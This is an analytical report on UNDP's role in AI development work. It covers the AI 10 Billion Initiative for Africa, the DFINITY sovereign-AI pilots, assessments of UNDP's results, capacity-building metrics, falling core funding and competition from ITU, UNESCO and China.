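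UNDP and the African Development Bank want to steer $1 billion a year into AI in Africa for ten years. They launched this AI 10 Billion Initiative with other partners at the Nairobi AI Forum in February 2026. In each country, the partners would first analyse where AI could raise productivity. They would then prepare public and private projects for financing and bring governments and investors together to fund them.

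UNDP (2026) announced a move "from launch to delivery" on 12 October 2026, after a visit to the bank's headquarters in Abidjan. The plan is to start work in five countries, which UNDP did not name, and expand to twenty by the end of 2027.

The announcement mentions no money committed by the bank, UNDP or anyone else. UNDP speaks of "orchestrating" the $1 billion a year. It says governments, development banks and private investors already have the capital and lack only a shared focus, and it invites them to join. The $10 billion is a sum still being sought, like the $3 billion for the proposed Global Fund for AI.

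The initiative's $10 billion fundraising target is small relative to the benefits UNDP links to it. UNDP says the initiative "can contribute to 25 million jobs", but $10 billion comes to $400 per job, so other investment would have to pay for most of them. UNDP also links the initiative to a $1 trillion gain in Africa's GDP by 2035, which is 100 times the target. That figure is the bank's projection of the most that inclusive AI adoption could add across the continent.

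### The DFINITY pilots

Many governments run public services on cloud systems owned by American or Chinese companies. Their citizens' data may then be subject to foreign laws and surveillance, and a supplier could in principle cut off the service. In August 2026 UNDP and the DFINITY Foundation, a Swiss technology organisation, announced pilots of AI software that would give governments more control over where their data and computing are located.

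*UN agency and DFINITY launch soverign AI pilots for governments* (Sabin, 2026) reports that UNDP planned to choose five countries for the pilots within about a month. Each government proposes a problem, and UNDP and DFINITY help turn it into a project that uses DFINITY's technology. One possible project would use AI to analyse medical scans from about 200,000 patients while the government keeps control of the data.

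The pilots may reduce one kind of dependence but create another, because a government that builds its services on DFINITY's technology will rely on DFINITY. The foundation's founder, Dominic Williams, told Sabin that a "kill switch" on a country's cloud and AI would bring the country to a halt, but he has an obvious interest in making that argument. The chair of Pakistan's digital authority says the country already has several applications running with DFINITY's tools. This suggests the technology can work in government, but not that it is cheaper or safer than the alternatives.

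Robert Pasicko, who leads UNDP's Alternative Finance Lab, told Sabin that UNDP would judge the pilots on factors including cost, ease of use and whether the officials involved thought the technology worth expanding. These are sensible tests of whether governments would want it, but they would not show whether patients' data were more secure or whether the AI read their scans correctly. The pilots are also meant to show where decentralised systems do not make sense, so a negative result would be useful too, provided UNDP publishes it. UNDP promised in its Strategic Plan to publish lessons from its failures.

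## Is UNDP the UN's country-level implementer on AI?

UNDP is one of several UN bodies that carry out AI work in developing countries. It has more offices than ITU or UNESCO but no authority over either. The evidence on whether its results last is weak.

### What UNDP claims

UNDP's *WSIS+20 Reporting Template* (2024) is its submission to the twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS). In it, UNDP says it has country offices in over 170 countries and territories and digital initiatives in more than 120. It describes itself as "uniquely positioned" to develop solutions with local roots, and as an "integrator within the UN System", particularly in digital development. In UN usage, an integrator brings together the work of several agencies.

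UNDP staff made the same case in December 2024 at the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on internet policy, in a session on putting the Global Digital Compact into practice in countries. According to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #42 Global Digital Cooperation* (2024), UNDP's head of partnerships, Yu Ping Chan, said country-level work mattered so much to UNDP because it was present in 170 countries and territories. Opp said governments asked UNDP for strategies, training, and advice on technology for public services, and had more recently begun to ask how to build an "AI ecosystem".

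These statements imply that UNDP is the natural implementer but don't call it "the" implementer. UNDP makes a stronger claim about its climate work. In June 2026 its Administrator, Alexander De Croo, told the Executive Board that UNDP was the largest implementer of climate and nature assistance in the UN system, according to an automatic transcript from the UN (2026). He described its AI work more loosely, as "a big practice".

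### How far its presence goes

ITU has about a dozen regional and area offices, and UNESCO has just over 50 field offices, many of which cover several countries. UNDP has many more offices than either, which matters for AI because an assessment or strategy takes months of meetings with ministries. In a survey for the donor network MOPAN (2026), 86% of respondents valued UNDP's wide geographical presence.

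Other agencies also rely on that presence. In March 2025 UNDP (2025) called itself the "operational backbone" of the UN development system because it ran the payroll for 70 UN entities and hosted shared UN premises in at least 121 countries. These services make UNDP hard to do without, but providing them is different from advising a government on AI.

UNDP has a presence in 170 countries and territories and does digital work in more than 120, but just over 40 are in the AI Sprint, and 26 AI Landscape Assessments have been completed. In its annual report for 2025, UNDP (2026) counts 49 million people in 39 countries under the heading of embedding digital technology in development.

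Even "digital work" is loosely defined. In its WSIS submission, UNDP said over 70% of its projects had digital components in 2023. Four months later, it said half did at the end of 2024. UNDP does not explain the difference. Either the share fell sharply in a year or UNDP changed what it counts.

UNDP's presence in a country sometimes leads to policy. UNDP reports that Sri Lanka based its first national AI strategy on the findings of an AI Landscape Assessment. But agencies with fewer offices can reach governments too. ITU works directly with telecommunications ministries and regulators, and UNESCO has a national commission in almost every member state and its own method for assessing AI readiness. UNDP and UNESCO have collaborated on AI assessments, so it can be hard to say which of them is the implementer in a given country.

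### Who leads in a country

Until 2019 UNDP managed the resident coordinator system, and its representative in a country was usually also the UN's resident coordinator there. A reform then separated the two jobs. UNDP kept its offices and projects but lost its formal leadership of the country team. In its current Strategic Plan, UNDP promises to support country teams "under the leadership of the resident coordinators".

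The integrator role was meant to give UNDP a new place in the UN system. The UNDP Independent Evaluation Office's *Evaluation of the UNDP Strategic Plan, 2022–2025* (2025) found that the role "remained unclear" and was underused, and that people saw UNDP's broad mandate as overlapping with those of other UN organisations. A year later, MOPAN similarly found that a fuller leadership role in countries would need a clearer concept, support from others and more money than UNDP has.

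Resident coordinators have a better claim to lead than UNDP. They work in more than 160 countries and territories, and 93% of host governments said in 2025 that coordinators provided strengthened leadership, according to the UN Sustainable Development Group (2026). However, their system received $236.1 million of the $281.8 million it needed in 2025, a shortfall of about 16%. A coordinator can bring agencies together, but will often need one of them to supply the specialists and run the project.

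Costa Rica shows that the agency implementing the UN's AI work in a country need not be UNDP. In early 2026 the UN team there launched the country's first national guide to AI for educators, meant to support more than 65,000 teachers and nearly one million students. *From Global Commitments to Classroom Reality* (Azevedo and Mora, 2026) credits the resident coordinator's office with leading the work. It names the education ministry, UNESCO and a Costa Rican university as partners and does not mention UNDP.

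The case is limited evidence. Azevedo works for the office that runs the resident coordinator system, and Mora works for the UN in Costa Rica. They present the guide as a model for other countries but give no results from classrooms. Education is also UNESCO's field. UNDP had a much larger part in Guatemala, where the subject was government as a whole. The choice of agency seems to depend on the subject and on which agencies have money and staff available.

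The UN's plan for implementing the Compact does not give UNDP the lead either. In the July 2025 draft of the implementation map, published by UNCTAD, member states and other stakeholders lead about 80% of the commitments. The UN's role within countries was due to grow in the year to September 2026, through country teams and agencies' existing programmes. The map's main text mentions UNDP only for its Digital Development Compass, an online tool that estimates a country's digital maturity from public data. It lists the tool beside similar ones from ITU and UNESCO.

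UNDP does have a formal role in the older WSIS process as a co-facilitator for capacity-building. It also leads the technical support group for the Joint SDG Fund's digital track with ITU. Both roles concern coordination between agencies at the global level.

### What the assessments found

MOPAN, which the OECD hosts, has 21 member governments. Its 2026 assessment of UNDP draws on a survey and existing evaluations. It separates outputs, which UNDP delivers directly, from outcomes, the changes that follow. In AI work, a completed assessment is an output, while a ministry's buying better systems because of it is an outcome.

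UNDP did well on outputs. Between 2022 and 2024 it met, on average, more than 90% of its targets across its main areas of work. MOPAN also praised its financial controls, staff management and country presence. But it rated UNDP "unsatisfactory" in three areas:

- **Results-based management:** UNDP's results framework does not allow a systematic assessment of what it contributes to long-term change.
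- **Efficiency:** UNDP delivers much of its work through scattered projects, which limits results at scale.
- **Sustainability:** the same scattered projects make it less likely that results will last.

UNDP is not unusual in struggling with sustainability. MOPAN's *Closing the UN Mandate-Results Gap* covers 15 UN entities. Seven were unsatisfactory or worse on sustainability, six were satisfactory, and two had too little data to rate. MOPAN also traces UNDP's difficulties partly to its funding model. Several MOPAN members are governments that fund the UN, so they could fix part of the problem themselves.

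The Independent Evaluation Office is part of UNDP but presents its findings to the Executive Board. Its evaluation covered January 2020 to September 2024. The evaluators used the "most significant change" method, looking for the largest positive and negative shifts rather than trying to add up all results. They consulted stakeholders, compared studies and analysed qualitative and quantitative data.

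The evaluators found that UNDP's digital work had widened access to services and improved some government functions, but that UNDP did not always take the next steps on data security, privacy and making systems work together. Its digital, innovation and finance work all had trouble moving from assessment to delivery. This matters for the AI Landscape Assessments, which are useful only if someone acts on them. The evaluators also found that UNDP relied on "anecdotal evidence" of its impact.

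Neither assessment is a test of UNDP's AI programmes. MOPAN rated the whole organisation, and the evaluation period ended when UNDP had completed only a handful of AI assessments. Newer AI projects could turn out better than the average, but they depend on the same offices, funding and reporting systems, and UNDP has not yet published evidence that they do better.

The main evidence on the other side is a survey of 11,000 development partners in 147 countries. UNDP reports in its Strategic Plan that 91% of the government leaders surveyed and 98% of the private sector leaders rated its support for implementation as quite or very helpful. These ratings come from people who have worked with UNDP, and they make it hard to argue that governments do not want its help. But the question was about UNDP's work in general. The survey is also compatible with the MOPAN ratings, because a minister can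 find UNDP very helpful with a project whose effects fade after the money runs out.

In its response to the evaluation, UNDP fully agreed with the recommendations to strengthen its systems thinking, business model and help with development finance. It only partly accepted a proposal to put governance at the centre of its work, arguing that poverty, energy and other subjects were equally essential. It also promised new guidelines and methods for assessing impact, such as contribution analysis, which tests whether a programme plausibly helped to cause a change.

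A year later, 12 of the 108 indicators in UNDP's *2025 IRRF Supplementary* (2026) fell below 75% of their targets for the year. The areas UNDP marked red included impact measurement and flexible funding. UNDP attributed these results to gaps in its knowledge infrastructure and web reach, and made closing them a priority for the next plan period.

### Does the number of people trained measure capacity?

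In November 2026, the UN's new scientific panel on AI discussed the value of training figures in a brief on capacity-building. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* says that figures for computing power, models and training "tell only part of the story". Countries also need expertise, relevant data, effective institutions, and the ability to evaluate and govern AI systems.

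A ministry could send fifty officials on a course and still lack usable records for an AI system, a budget to run one, and anyone with the authority to reject a bad product. Some training counts are also small. In its WSIS submission, UNDP reported training more than 50 policymakers from seven countries in data governance, or about seven per country.

Language is one example of what to test instead. The panel found large gaps in AI performance in many underrepresented languages, and users can get around safety protections more easily in some of them. With test questions written with native speakers, a government could find such problems before using a system in a clinic or benefits office. Few training figures would measure whether a government can do this.

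The panel's findings also support part of UNDP's approach. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reported the panel's conclusion that countries can build narrow systems for particular tasks or adapt open models without developing their own frontier model. The panel also found that data and its governance have the highest reuse value but attract the least investment. UNDP already works on local-language data and reviews institutions in its AI assessments, so it is active in the right areas, though its indicators are further behind.

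### Falling core funding

UNDP's core resources fell from $967 million in 2010 to $581 million in 2024, according to ImpactAlpha's *UNDP seeks to do more with less as SDG progress lags*. UNDP figures show that they then dropped by almost a quarter in one year.

| Contributions to UNDP | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core resources | $581 million | $442 million | −24% |
| Earmarked resources | $4.3 billion | $4.6 billion | +6% |
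| Thematic funds | $133 million | $115 million | −14% |
| Government financing | $1.2 billion | $1.4 billion | +17% |

The rows overlap, so they do not add up to a total. Core funding made up about 9% of UNDP's combined core and earmarked contributions in 2025 ($442 million ÷ $5.04 billion), lower than the 12% in the Strategic Plan. Core contributions also fell across the UN system, by 27% in 2025, according to the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation's *Cut to the Quick* (2026).

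De Croo told the Executive Board that each dollar of core funding allows UNDP to "leverage" ten dollars of earmarked money. The ratio of earmarked to core funding was close to ten to one in 2025, up from about seven to one in 2024, but it rose mainly because core funding fell. The ratio is therefore weak evidence that one kind of money attracts the other.

UNDP has not announced that it will leave any large group of countries. In the Strategic Plan, it warned that worsening finances might require "hard decisions", including some that affect its geographic presence. In June 2026 De Croo described UNDP as present in 170 countries and territories and promised that it would stay, even in the most difficult circumstances.

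A UNDP country office can stay open but lose the staff who can help with AI. The evaluators had already found a shortage of technical expertise in some countries, and weaker digital support in low-income and fragile states. Earmarked funding is unlikely to fix this by itself, because it goes where a donor has an interest or a government can pay. Many of the countries that lag in AI are among those least able to pay, so UNDP may be least helpful on AI where its offices are hardest to replace.

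### Separate processes and other suppliers

At the December 2024 forum session, Anriette Esterhuysen of the Association for Progressive Communications, an internet rights network, objected to separate processes for the Compact. She argued for merging its implementation with the existing WSIS work to avoid overburdening countries. In a small digital ministry, the same few officials may answer questionnaires, attend reviews and manage projects for several UN bodies.

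When the General Assembly concluded the WSIS review in December 2025, states made the Internet Governance Forum permanent and asked the UN Group on the Information Society, which includes UNDP, for a joint roadmap to bring WSIS and the Compact closer together. But they did not merge the two, and the Compact will still have its own high-level review in 2027.

Governments also have a growing choice of suppliers. ITU's AI Skills Coalition brings together AI courses from companies, universities and UN bodies. UNESCO's programme on AI and digital transformation in the public sector includes training for civil servants. Both overlap with UNDP's training of officials, and a government could reasonably use all three. UNDP works with both agencies, including on UNESCO's global forum on public-sector AI and digital transformation. But UNDP's evaluators found that specialised agencies and private companies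 were making it harder for UNDP to keep the lead in every field.

UNDP also faces competition from outside the UN. In July 2026 China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, a year after proposing it. China presents it as a way to help developing countries share in AI. It is too new to compare with UNDP on results. Some governments may prefer UNDP because no single AI power leads it, although UNDP runs capacity-building programmes with Google and Intel, which have AI products to sell.
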